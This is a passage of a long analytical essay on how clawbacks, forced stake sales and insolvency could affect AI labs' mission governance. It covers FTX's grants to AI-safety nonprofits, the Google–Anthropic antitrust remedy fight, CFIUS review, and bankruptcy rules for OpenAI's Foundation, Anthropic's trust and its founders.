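FTX and its charitable foundation gave money to many organisations that study or try to reduce the risks of AI. Several belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. These groups had issued no shares, and most could offer the estate only cash.

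The Alignment Research Center had received $1.25 million in FTX funding. Its model-testing team, then called ARC Evals, later became the independent evaluator METR. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the organisation said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set aside the full amount to return. It called the decision "particularly straightforward" because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other funders were willing to fill the gap. It also reserved the right to reconsider if customers were unexpectedly repaid in full. Customers were later repaid in full, measured in dollars, but those who had held bitcoin missed its rise in price.

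The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to demand the center's records. Bankruptcy courts can order this kind of disclosure before anyone files a lawsuit, so a grantee may have legal bills even if the estate never sues.

Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism projects, repaid far more. When the settlement reached the court, *Habryka's Quick takes* pointed out that Effective Ventures' US arm had agreed to return all of the $22.5 million it received in 2022. In exchange, the estate dropped its claims to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Those claims were much weaker because the 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the 2019 payments were too old for the two-year federal rule. Effective Ventures had already found the money for the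 settlement, so its projects didn't have to contribute.

Effective Ventures had also passed some of its FTX money on to others. The estate told the court that suing many small recipients would cost too much to be worth it, and that those recipients might have extra defences. Being small and one step removed from the donor therefore gave these groups some practical protection.

Other nonprofits also returned everything. BERI, which supports research on existential risk, did so after settlement proceedings. CarbonPlan (2024), a climate research group, heard from the estate's lawyers in December 2023 about a donation of roughly $200,000. It had already spent much of the money on research but agreed to pay after consulting its lawyers and board.

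Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, could not afford to do the same. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that the organization had received about $4 million from FTX in 2022 and had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse. Lightcone asked its two largest funders for money to repay the creditors. One refused, and the other gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000, or 17.5% of the grants. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer, and sued.

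The estate's complaint also covered a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid towards a property purchase. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned that money and that the company handling the sale still held it. He also admitted that he left some of the estate's early messages unanswered because every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait. He later thought this was "kind of a mistake".

### Why innocence did not protect the grantees

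The best guide to how courts treat these grants is a February 2026 ruling by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on AI, had received $685,000 in two payments from FTX's foundation. Goodly argued that the money had never belonged to the estate because the foundation wasn't part of the bankruptcy.

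Chief Judge Karen Owens let the clawback claims continue. The complaint alleged that FTX's insiders controlled the foundation, funded it mainly with mixed customer deposits, and sent each payment through it to Goodly on the same day. If the estate proves this, the court can treat the foundation and the bankrupt companies as one. A nonprofit therefore can't assume that a grant is safe just because it came from the donor's foundation rather than the donor.

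The judge also accepted that the gifts could have been part of the fraud. Donations improved the insiders' reputations, which helped them hide the missing money and attract new investors. The Embed purchase had plausible business reasons, but the complaint against Goodly suggested none for the grants. An estate may therefore find it easier to allege fraudulent intent behind a gift than behind an investment.

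The judge did dismiss one claim against Goodly, for unjust enrichment, because the estate hadn't alleged that Goodly knew about the fraud. Under Delaware law, such a claim usually requires some wrongdoing or mistake. The estate could ask to amend that claim, and it didn't need to show that Goodly knew about the fraud for its other claims.

Congress has protected some charitable gifts from constructive-fraud claims since 1998, but only those made by "a natural person". An individual's gifts are safe if they come to no more than 15% of the donor's gross annual income, or if a larger gift fits the donor's usual practice. Habryka argued that including companies and foundations would have been a big improvement. A commenter replied that the exception doesn't cover actual fraud, so extending it still wouldn't have helped Lightcone much. The commenter also thought that a charity had at least done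 some of its work with the money, while the victims had got nothing. Stronger protection would also give a failing company's owners a reason to hand its money to their favourite causes.

These limits could affect the stock gifts that Anthropic's founders have pledged. Suppose a founder donates a large block of shares and then goes bankrupt. The gift could easily exceed 15% of the founder's annual income, so the charity might have to show that the gift fitted an established habit of giving. If the charity couldn't show this, and the founder was insolvent when making the gift, the estate could recover the shares and their votes.

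### Buying out an investor

A lab that is worried about an investor may want to buy back the investor's shares. The buyback can lead to a clawback if either side later fails, because the lab's estate may argue that the price was too high, or the investor's estate that it was too low.

In the Binance case, FTX's side allegedly paid too much to buy back shares. Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, bought 20% of FTX in 2019 for $18.3 million, and later got 18.4% of its US business for two dollars. In July 2021 FTX's side bought back both stakes with cryptocurrency worth about $1.76 billion. The estate alleges that Alameda couldn't afford this and took around $1 billion from customer deposits to pay for it. Fortune's *FTX sues Binance and former CEO Zhao for $1.8 billion* (2024) reported that FTX sued in November 2024, a day before the second anniversary of its bankruptcy.

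In her July 2026 *Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants' Motions to Dismiss the Complaint*, Judge Owens of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware allowed the core of the case to proceed. She dismissed claims that Zhao's tweets had destroyed FTX, because FTX's own fraud had already caused most of the damage. She also dismissed from the case two Binance executives who had only held shares on the company's behalf. Binance and Zhao must still defend the claims over the $1.76 billion, and the court has not decided whether they must repay any of it.

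The ruling makes three points that matter to anyone planning a buyback.

- An arbitration clause in the buyback contract doesn't cover clawback claims. They belong to the creditors, who never signed the contract.
- The safe harbour needs detailed evidence. Binance relied on a presentation showing that Alameda held $631 million of securities investments, but the presentation didn't show what kinds of contract these were, who the other parties were or when they existed. Binance can raise the defence again later.
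- A high market price may not be enough. The estate says that shares in an insolvent company were worthless, even if outside investors who didn't know about the fraud would have paid billions for them.

It can also matter which company paid. Alameda funded the purchase, but other FTX companies got the shares and, according to the estate, never repaid Alameda. The same problem could affect a lab's ordinary share sales. If one company in an investor's group pays $500 million and a sister company receives the shares, the first company's estate can argue that the company got nothing in return.

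In 2022, Alameda's investment arm paid $70 million for 5% of LayerZero, a cryptocurrency software company. As FTX was collapsing, LayerZero bought the stake back by forgiving a $45 million loan. FTX's estate sued in September 2023, calling the buyback a "fire-sale transaction", according to Coinlume's *LayerZero Reaches Settlement with FTX Estate Over $21M Legal Dispute*.

If the shares were still worth $70 million, LayerZero got them for 64% of their value. Even at a fair price, the deal could have been a preference, because a creditor received valuable property for an old debt just before the bankruptcy. Dubey reports in *LayerZero CEO Announces Settlement with FTX Estate* that LayerZero settled in January 2025 after two years and millions of dollars in legal fees. The company's chief executive said the original repurchase amount had gone back to the estate.

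A buyback is safest when it happens long before the investor is in trouble and an independent valuer or a rival bidder supports the price. If the investor is close to failing and the lab buys the shares for less than they are worth, it may be sued for the difference. After the investor files for bankruptcy, the lab can ask the bankruptcy court to approve the purchase.

### Who is more exposed

Nonprofits are much more exposed than labs for each dollar they receive. A lab that sold its shares in good faith at a fair price should owe nothing, while a nonprofit may have to repay its whole grant. But a lab's total loss can be far larger, because the investments are so big. If an investor overpaid by 10% on a $30 billion investment, its estate could try to recover $3 billion, more than a hundred times what Effective Ventures' US arm repaid.

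A lab can reduce this risk when it sells the shares. It should keep evidence of how it set the price, particularly if one investor supplies most of the round, and make sure the company paying is the one that receives the shares. It should also ask where the money comes from and record the answers, which may later be its best proof of good faith. If an investor fails, the lab can offer to help the estate sell its shares, which gives the estate a reason not to sue.

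Nonprofits have fewer legal defences against clawbacks, so they need to prepare financially. A group that depends on one company for most of its budget should ask for the company's audited accounts, spread its spending over the life of the grant and find out in advance whether another funder would help with a repayment. If the donor wants research or testing, a contract at a market price is safer than a gift, because the work then counts as value given for the money. If a demand for repayment arrives, the experience of FTX's grantees suggests hiring a lawyer quickly and replying early.

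Clawbacks from nonprofits could also weaken outside checks on AI labs. Outside evaluators are among the few people who can check whether a lab is keeping its safety promises, and one such group, ARC Evals, tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. If the same company funds a lab and its evaluators, the company's collapse could leave the lab with its cash and board intact while the evaluators run out of money. The threat to a lab's governance is more direct if its controlling body depends on gifts, because a clawback could then leave the people who appoint the directors short of money.

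## Stake sales forced by governments and courts

A solvent shareholder can still lose its stake in a lab. In November 2024 the US Department of Justice asked a federal court to make Google give up its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic, although Google could easily pay its debts and no lender had a claim on the shares.

US authorities can force a shareholder to sell its stake on three legal grounds. A court can order a sale to remedy a breach of antitrust law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can press a foreign owner to sell if its stake threatens national security, and the president can order the sale. Prosecutors can seize shares bought with the proceeds of a crime.

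| | Antitrust remedy | Foreign-investment review | Criminal forfeiture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the deadline | The court, or the regulator in a settlement | CFIUS in an agreement with the owner, or the president in an order | Prosecutors and the court, often with no fixed date |
| Who approves the buyer | Usually the regulator, under the court's supervision | CFIUS | The US Marshals Service, with the court's approval if it sells before the case ends |
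| Is the lab heard? | Usually only through a written brief | Usually, but in private | Only if it claims a legal interest in the shares |

### The proposal to make Google sell

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopolies in internet search and search advertising, mainly by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make Google the default search engine. The Justice Department and a group of states feared that Google would use AI to extend its hold over search, so one of the remedies they then proposed would have banned Google from owning any interest in a rival search or AI company.

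Anthropic asked to take part in the case in February 2025. It told the court that the proposal had "blindsided" it, and that Google was a minority investor with non-voting shares and no board seat, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* quotes Anthropic's warning that a "forced, expedited sale" could lower its market value and make it harder to raise money. Anthropic also argued that weakening it would help its much larger rivals and so cause the harm to competition that the government wanted to prevent, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

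The government was willing to let Anthropic file a written brief but opposed testimony from Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. It said Anthropic had waited too long, since the government had first raised a forced split in October, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*. It also argued that Google already represented Anthropic's interests adequately, as MLex's *DOJ asks US judge to block Anthropic intervention* (2025) reports. That was doubtful, because Google would have wanted to keep the shares or get a good price for them, while Anthropic also cared about who bought them and how the sale would affect its next funding round.

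On March 7, three weeks after Anthropic's request, the government dropped the ban because evidence gathered for the remedies trial had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", according to the US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). The government asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Anthropic opposed that too, calling it a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies, according to techpartner.news' *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*.

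Mehta refused in April to let Anthropic join the case as a party. He wrote that neither company had said Google wanted to invest more, and that the harm Anthropic feared "may therefore never come to pass", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case* (2025). Google has since invested more, including about $10 billion alongside Anthropic's listing.

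In September 2025 Mehta rejected the notice requirement as well. Google's illegal conduct had involved contracts, and *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) notes that none of it was an anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture. A court can restrain conduct related to the violation it has found but can't use the case to prevent every possible future violation. For similar reasons, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which Google had not used to impose the illegal restraints.

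The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (December 2025) limits Google's distribution contracts and requires it to share some search data with competitors. Google kept its Anthropic shares. Both sides appealed and asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government is challenging Google's freedom to share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The case is therefore unlikely to force a sale of the Anthropic stake.

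### If a regulator challenged the stake itself

Mehta's reasoning would protect Google less in a case about the investment. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans share purchases that may substantially reduce competition, and the natural remedy for a violation is to sell the shares. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into AI investments when she led the Federal Trade Commission, recently said that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators worried about.

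Non-voting stock might not be a sufficient defence. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that the chemical company du Pont had broken section 7 by owning 23% of General Motors, one of its customers. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares if it passed most of their votes to its own shareholders. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough and ordered du Pont to give up the whole stake.

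If a similar order forced Google to sell its stake, its Class N stock would generally become voting stock once sold. Google owns 1.77 billion shares, worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Added to the 7.73 billion Class A shares, they would make up 18.6% of the class and carry 9.3% of the general vote while the founders' special share exists.

The length of the deadline would affect who got those votes. Suppose 200 million Anthropic shares trade each day and Google limits its sales to a tenth of that to avoid pushing down the price. The sale would take 89 trading days, or a little over four months. With a 60-day deadline, Google's sales would have to make up about a fifth of all trading, so it would probably look for one or two large private buyers instead.

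An order against Amazon would also have to cover its convertible notes, which are loans to Anthropic that Amazon can exchange for shares. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), so converting them would be very profitable. Amazon can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, unless it waives that cap. If a court made Amazon sell its 1.94 billion shares but left out the notes, Amazon could convert the notes into another 1.54 billion shares, a stake of about 10%.

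A sale would also not end Anthropic's dependence on Google or Amazon. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft also brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

### When CFIUS can review a buyer

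When Congress expanded the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in 2018, it specified that they cover deals arising from a bankruptcy or another default on a debt. CFIUS can review a purchase by a foreign person, which includes a US fund that foreigners control, in two situations.

In one, the buyer gets control, meaning the power to decide important matters for the company. No minimum percentage applies, but a stake of 10% or less doesn't count if the buyer is purely passive. In the other, the buyer gets a smaller stake in a company that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, along with at least one of these rights:

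- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat or the right to nominate someone to either
- a role in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

A leading AI lab would probably meet the technology or data test, though this depends on current export controls and what the lab stores about its users.

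| What a foreign buyer gets from a failed investor | Can CFIUS review it? |
| --- | --- |
| 60% of the lab's votes and the power to choose its board | Yes |
| 5% of the shares and a board observer | Yes, if the lab meets the technology or data test |
| 5% of the shares, with ordinary votes and financial reports | Probably not |
| A claim on the shares as security for a loan | Usually not when it makes the loan, but possibly once a default is close |

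Mubadala's purchase of 2.9% of Anthropic from FTX's estate looks most like the case in the third row, because the sale agreement gave Mubadala no board seat and financial reports don't count as technical information. CFIUS could have reviewed the purchase only if Mubadala had obtained further rights.

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but a buyer must file in advance, for example, if a foreign government owns at least 49% of the buyer and the buyer gets at least 25% of the votes in a company that meets the technology or data test. A full review takes up to 90 days, plus 15 more if the case goes to the president, and CFIUS can extend the review in extraordinary circumstances.

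### How national-security sales run

The AI chip company Rain raised $25 million in 2022 in a round led by Prosperity7, a venture capital fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco. Sam Altman had also invested in Rain. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that Prosperity7 had sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, after a CFIUS review. CFIUS keeps its files confidential, so outsiders don't know what deadline it set or which rights concerned it. The sale removed a foreign investor but also left a young company without a backer that could have paid for its next funding round.

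More is known about the case of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people. The Chinese games company Kunlun bought about 60% of it in 2016 and the rest in 2018, for roughly $245 million in all, without asking CFIUS for approval. The committee later objected, apparently because Grindr held users' locations, messages and HIV status, which a foreign government could have used for blackmail. In May 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr by June 30, 2020, and to keep its sensitive data out of China until then.

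Kunlun had more than 13 months to find a buyer and made a large profit. In March 2020 it agreed to sell nearly all of Grindr to San Vicente, a US investor group, for $608.5 million, and the deal closed that June with CFIUS's approval. Reuters reported the same month that people involved in the purchase had earlier business ties to Kunlun, so even a sale with a long deadline and official screening can leave doubts about who is behind the buyer.

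CFIUS has no time limit for reviewing a deal that nobody filed, so a lab's shareholder could face an order years after it invested. In *Ralls* (2014), a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farm projects in Oregon, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it. The court based that right on Ralls's ownership of the projects, so a lab could not claim it just because it preferred one buyer to another.

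### Robinhood buys its own shares

Sam Bankman-Fried's shares in Robinhood went back to Robinhood. Emergent, an Antiguan company he mostly owned, had bought about 7.6% of Robinhood in 2022 with money borrowed from Alameda. After FTX collapsed, the shares were claimed by Bankman-Fried, FTX and BlockFi, a cryptocurrency lender to which Emergent had pledged them.

Prosecutors seized the 55.3 million Robinhood shares in January 2023. The automatic stay in bankruptcy doesn't stop a criminal case, so none of the estates could prevent the seizure. The next month, Robinhood announced that its board had authorised it to try to buy the shares. It completed the purchase on September 1, paying the US Marshals Service $605.7 million, or $10.96 a share, after a federal court in New York approved the deal.

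The sale took place a month before Bankman-Fried's trial began. The court could allow it that early because the cash replaced the shares, and the rival claimants could continue their dispute over the money. Robinhood didn't have to wait for a verdict or for the claimants to settle who owned the shares.

A buyback suits mission governance well because a Delaware company cannot vote its own shares. If a lab bought back non-voting stock, the votes that an outside buyer would have received would never be created. But the remaining shareholders' percentages would rise. If Anthropic bought back all of Google's stock, Amazon's stake would go from 14.6% to 16.9%.

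Robinhood had the cash to buy a fairly small stake, and its shares traded every day, so the court could easily judge the price. Anthropic could not buy Google's stake, which is worth far more than the roughly $94 billion Anthropic raised in its public listing. OpenAI would have the same problem with SoftBank's stake. A lab can more realistically buy part of a large stake or all of a small one.

The federal forfeiture statute also helps labs because an owner's right expires if the government can't use or sell it. A personal right to appoint a director would therefore probably end with the seizure. A lab would find it harder to protect a right of first refusal. After a forfeiture order, outsiders generally have 30 days from the government's notice to claim a legal interest in the property, and a court might decide that an unused option to buy doesn't qualify.

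### When official screening protects a lab's mission

National-security screening helps a lab's mission most when the buyer is a hostile state that wants the lab's technology or a say in how the lab uses it. Unlike the lab, CFIUS can look through layers of holding companies, reopen a purchase from years earlier and block a buyer even if a bankruptcy court has approved the sale.

But CFIUS considers only whether a foreign buyer threatens national security. An American hedge fund could buy a failed investor's shares and campaign for less spending on safety without CFIUS review. The third right on the list above also excludes influence that comes from voting shares, so a foreign fund could acquire enough votes to help block a charter amendment and still be outside the committee's jurisdiction, provided it had no other special rights and did not gain control.

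Governments may also want things that a lab's mission forbids. Suppose a lab refuses to build autonomous weapons, and two bidders want a large block of its shares. A pension fund from an allied country supports the refusal, while a US defence contractor wants to end it. If the fund asked for a board seat, CFIUS could delay or reject its bid, but it would have no power over the contractor's bid. Britain's newspaper law comes closer to protecting a mission, since its purpose is to keep the press independent of foreign states. Anthropic's refusal of Saudi buyers in 2024 shows why a lab benefits from being able to reject buyers for its own reasons.

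Antitrust regulators apply yet another test, which can conflict with CFIUS's. If a court ordered Google to sell its Anthropic shares, antitrust regulators would probably object to Amazon or Microsoft as the buyer. Foreign state funds are among the few others that could pay $147 billion, and CFIUS might object to them if they asked for a board seat or technical information. If the deadline were short, Google might have to accept a low price from whichever buyer could satisfy both CFIUS and the antitrust regulators.

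Du Pont avoided this problem by distributing most of its General Motors shares to its own stockholders in stages between 1962 and 1965. If Google did the same, hundreds of thousands of investors might receive votes in Anthropic, but no single buyer would get the whole block. Anthropic would also avoid a rushed sale at a discount. A lab facing an antitrust order against one of its shareholders could propose such a distribution in its brief, since it would serve both competition and the mission.

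## When the lab or its controlling body becomes insolvent

A controlling body can protect a lab from a failed shareholder's creditors only if its own creditors can't take its power. The lab must also stay solvent, because a bankrupt lab's creditors can cancel the shares that let the controlling body choose directors.

### Can creditors take over a nonprofit?

Creditors can't force most charities into bankruptcy. Section 303(a) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code allows an involuntary filing against a corporation only if it is a "moneyed, business, or commercial corporation".

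In 2005 several contractors tried to force Mesa Ridge, which owned a 220-unit apartment complex for low-income tenants, into bankruptcy. Mesa Ridge belonged to a charity but collected rent and hired contractors much like any landlord. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion on Motion for Summary Judgment* (2005) ruled that the contractors could not do this. The court looked at Mesa Ridge's powers under state law and then at its actual activities. It found that charging for services does not by itself make a charity commercial, and it distinguished an earlier case in which a nonprofit spent 90% of its time on for-profit activities.

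The OpenAI Foundation is a charity under its charter and for tax purposes. A creditor would point out that it controls a business worth $852 billion. The Foundation could answer that a separate company owns the business, and that the Foundation itself only makes grants and chooses directors. It would probably win, though courts have mostly applied this test to far smaller organisations. That company has no such protection, because it exists partly to earn profits for investors.

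Section 303(a) protects a charity only from being forced into bankruptcy. A creditor can still sue the charity, win a judgment and ask a state court to seize property or appoint a receiver. The creditor would probably go after the Foundation's ordinary OpenAI shares, about 26% of the company at the October 2025 restructuring, because they have a market price. The Foundation is more likely to run short of cash than to owe more than it owns, because it has promised to give away $25 billion and most of its wealth is in unlisted shares. An assessor should check whether grantees could enforce those promises in court, and whether the Foundation has pledged any shares to a lender.

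If the Foundation filed for bankruptcy voluntarily, charity law would still apply to its property. Section 363(d) allows a charity's estate to sell property only as the charity could have outside bankruptcy. Section 541(f) applies the same rule when a tax-exempt charity transfers property to an organisation that isn't a tax-exempt charity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could therefore still challenge a sale of the power to appoint OpenAI's directors. Creditors also couldn't convert a charity's chapter 11 case into a chapter 7 liquidation unless the charity asked for it.

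If OpenAI's business failed while the Foundation stayed solvent, creditors of the business could ask a court to merge the two estates. ABI's *§ 303(a)* lists a similar attempt against the Catholic Archdiocese of St. Paul and Minneapolis, whose creditors wanted to add the property of more than 200 Catholic nonprofits to its estate. The Eighth Circuit refused in 2018 because the creditors had not alleged enough facts to challenge those organisations' nonprofit status.

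### A trust that may be unable to go bankrupt

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't enter bankruptcy, even voluntarily. Most trusts aren't eligible, but a "business trust" is, because the U.S. Code (2017) counts it as a corporation. To decide whether a trust qualifies, courts generally ask whether it exists to run a business for profit. ABI reports that in 2023 a Georgia court held that the Two Rivers Irrevocable Trust was not a business trust because its purpose was to hold property for family and estate planning. Anthropic's trust holds a single share with no economic rights, and it has no beneficiaries who could receive a profit.

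A creditor with a judgment against the trust would have to enforce it in state court, and the trust would have no automatic stay to delay collection. The creditor would find little to take, because the Class T share pays nothing and could raise money only through a sale of its power to elect four of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's charter probably restricts such a sale, since loops found that the September version had to exempt the trust's own voting agreement from its definition of a transfer.

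A trustee's personal bankruptcy should not matter either. The trustees hold the share for the trust's purpose, not for themselves, so their own creditors have no claim to it. The same is true of the trust's administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with only narrow powers, according to Morley and colleagues.

The trust is more vulnerable to Anthropic's insolvency than to its own. An agreement lets the trustees ask Anthropic for the information and resources they reasonably need. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its estate might reject that agreement, and the trustees could lose their budget for lawyers and advisers when they most needed them.

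Anthropic can also sue to enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders that have owned enough stock for long enough. If Anthropic went bankrupt, whoever ran its estate would probably acquire the company's right to sue. A chapter 7 trustee working for creditors could then sue the trust's trustees, alleging that they had misused their powers. Someone who had just bought a failed investor's shares would have to hold them for the required period before suing.

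### When a founder goes bankrupt

The seven members of Anthropic's Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, has no say over the Class F share. His personal debts therefore can't affect the share, but those of the other seven might.

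Suppose one of the seven owes $500 million and can't pay. If the Founder LLC is a Delaware company, a creditor's only remedy against the founder's interest in it is a charging order, which entitles the creditor to any money the company pays that founder, but not to a vote. The Class F share earns nothing, so the order would be worthless. The creditor would do much better to pursue the founder's 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

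A bankruptcy petition is harder to analyse. By default, a member of a Delaware limited liability company who files for bankruptcy stops being a member, and the estate gets only the member's economic rights. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this rule in *Zachman v. Real Time Cloud Services* (2020). But a bankruptcy court could decide that federal law overrides the rule, because the rule takes rights away from someone for going bankrupt. In the Texas case that Jones Day described, the estate also got the member's non-economic rights.

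The other founders could argue that their agreement is too personal for a stranger to take over. That argument failed for the minority partner in the Genesis nursing home, but it would be stronger here because the Founder LLC exists so that particular people can vote a share. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan.

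If the argument failed, the bankruptcy trustee would have one vote out of seven. That vote would usually change nothing, but if the other founders split three to three, the trustee, who works for one founder's creditors, would decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote. Without the trustee's vote, there would be no majority and the Class F share would follow the Class A result.

A founder can also lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The limit on selling shares could matter most in a bankruptcy. Lichtenberg puts the share of stock a founder can give away at 98%, which implies that each must keep about 2%, or 4.8 million shares. An estate that sold everything would probably fall below that minimum. Because the rule applies whether or not a founder is bankrupt, it should survive the ban on clauses triggered by bankruptcy.

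The founders can name ranked successors, whose identities are confidential, and Ya Libnan reports that successors count towards the three-member minimum. Several founders could therefore go bankrupt without ending the Class F share, but outsiders couldn't tell in advance who would vote it. An assessor should read the founders' agreement, which Anthropic filed as Exhibit 99.2, for the rules on bankruptcy, pledges and divorce.

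A company with only one owner is much more fragile. In *Albright* (2003), a Colorado bankruptcy court gave the trustee full control of a limited liability company because its only member was bankrupt and there were no other members to protect. A lab whose controlling votes belonged to one person's company could lose its mission governance if a divorce settlement or failed property investment bankrupted that person.

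The Founder LLC also needs to avoid debts of its own. It has no obvious reason to borrow, but as the controlling shareholder of a Delaware company, it owes duties to the other shareholders. If Class A holders sued it for abusing its control and won damages it couldn't pay, they would become its creditors, and the Class F share may be all it owns.

### How a lab's creditors can cancel its mission share

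Anthropic is a long way from insolvency. It had $131 billion on hand before its listing, which raised about $94 billion more, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counts $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic had to pay the $800 billion evenly over ten years, it would need $80 billion a year for computing alone. Four quarters like its third would bring in $67 billion. Anthropic can therefore meet its commitments only if it keeps growing, raises more money or renegotiates.

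A lab's promise to buy computing power in 2032 isn't a debt today, but if the lab goes bankrupt and rejects the contract, the supplier can claim damages, minus whatever it could earn by selling the capacity to someone else. For leases of land and buildings, the Code limits the landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years' worth. A 20-year lease like the one OpenAI is expected to take in Ohio would reach the three-year limit. Equipment leases and cloud contracts have no such cap, so the lab's chip and cloud suppliers could easily become its largest creditors.

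Broadcom could be one of these creditors, since it takes Anthropic's notes in place of rent. The interest is added to the debt every quarter, as Rijo explains. At an annual rate of 9%, each $10 billion of notes grows to about $10.9 billion in a year.

Shareholders rank last in a bankruptcy because they agreed to take the profits left after everyone else had been paid. Secured lenders come first, up to the value of their collateral, followed by the costs of the case, some wages and taxes, and then unsecured creditors. Suppose a lab is worth $60 billion and owes $105 billion. A reorganisation plan might divide it like this:

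| Group | Amount owed | What it receives | Share of the votes afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secured lenders | $15 billion | $15 billion of new debt | None |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | $45 billion | $22.5 billion of new shares | 50% |
| Bondholders | $27 billion | $13.5 billion of new shares | 30% |
| Other unsecured creditors | $18 billion | $9 billion of new shares | 20% |
| Old shareholders | Nothing | Nothing | None |
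| Holder of the mission share | Nothing | Nothing | None |

The plan would cancel every old class of stock, including the one that elected most of the directors. Delaware law lets a company carry out a confirmed plan, and adopt a new charter under it, without a vote of its directors or shareholders, so the class votes that normally protect the mission share would not apply.

If unsecured creditors reject a reorganization plan and won't be paid in full, the owners who rank below them generally can't keep any property on account of their old stake. A controlling body might argue that it should still keep its share because the share has no financial value for creditors to take. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Ahlers* (1988), in which two farmers wanted to keep an insolvent farm, arguing that their ownership of it was worthless. The court quoted an older case that treated a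 stake held "only for purposes of control" as property.

Creditors could still agree to keep the mission share, and might do so if they expected the lab's best researchers to leave without it or if a government customer insisted on it. A class of creditors accepts a plan if those in favour make up more than half of the creditors voting and hold two-thirds of the voters' claims by value. If the suppliers in the example voted in the same class as the other unsecured creditors, they would hold half of the class's claims by value and could block any plan that kept the trust.

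The Code also requires a reorganised company's charter to ban non-voting shares and to distribute voting power appropriately among its classes of shares. Amazon and Google own non-voting stock in Anthropic. If Anthropic failed while owing them money, they could receive voting shares in the reorganised company, subject to antitrust review. Creditors who wanted to recreate the trust's special share would have to persuade the judge that letting it elect most of the board was an appropriate distribution of voting power.

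A sale of all the lab's assets would bypass the mission share without cancelling it. The trust would still elect most of the directors of a company that no longer owned any models. For OpenAI's Foundation, both its ordinary shares and its power to choose directors would lose their value, leaving it with much less money for grants.

### What directors owe once creditors are unpaid

When a Delaware company becomes insolvent, its directors still owe their duties to the company rather than to its creditors. But creditors gain the right to sue on the company's behalf if directors breach those duties, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Gheewalla* (2007). Directors can keep the business running and take reasonable risks to save it.

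A public benefit corporation's directors also keep their balancing duty, and unpaid creditors are clearly among the people whose interests they must weigh. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a creditor probably couldn't sue just because the board had given the mission too much weight. It would need to show something worse, such as a director who profited personally or a board that gave away valuable models knowing the company couldn't pay its debts. No Delaware court seems to have decided how far the balancing duty protects directors when the company is insolvent.

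The directors have less freedom after a bankruptcy filing, because a debtor in possession must act for its creditors. The *Drakes Landing* ruling, which freed directors from having to seek the best price, would then help them very little. A board that wants to negotiate a sale with safety conditions should therefore start while the lab can still pay its debts.

### Can a special share block a bankruptcy filing?

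One possible defence is to require the controlling body's consent before the lab can file for bankruptcy. Lenders have sought similar power through a "golden share", a small stake with a veto over major decisions. Judges have ruled differently on these vetoes, partly depending on who held them.

| Case | Who held the veto | Stake as an owner | Stake as a creditor | Could the veto stop the filing? |
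| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
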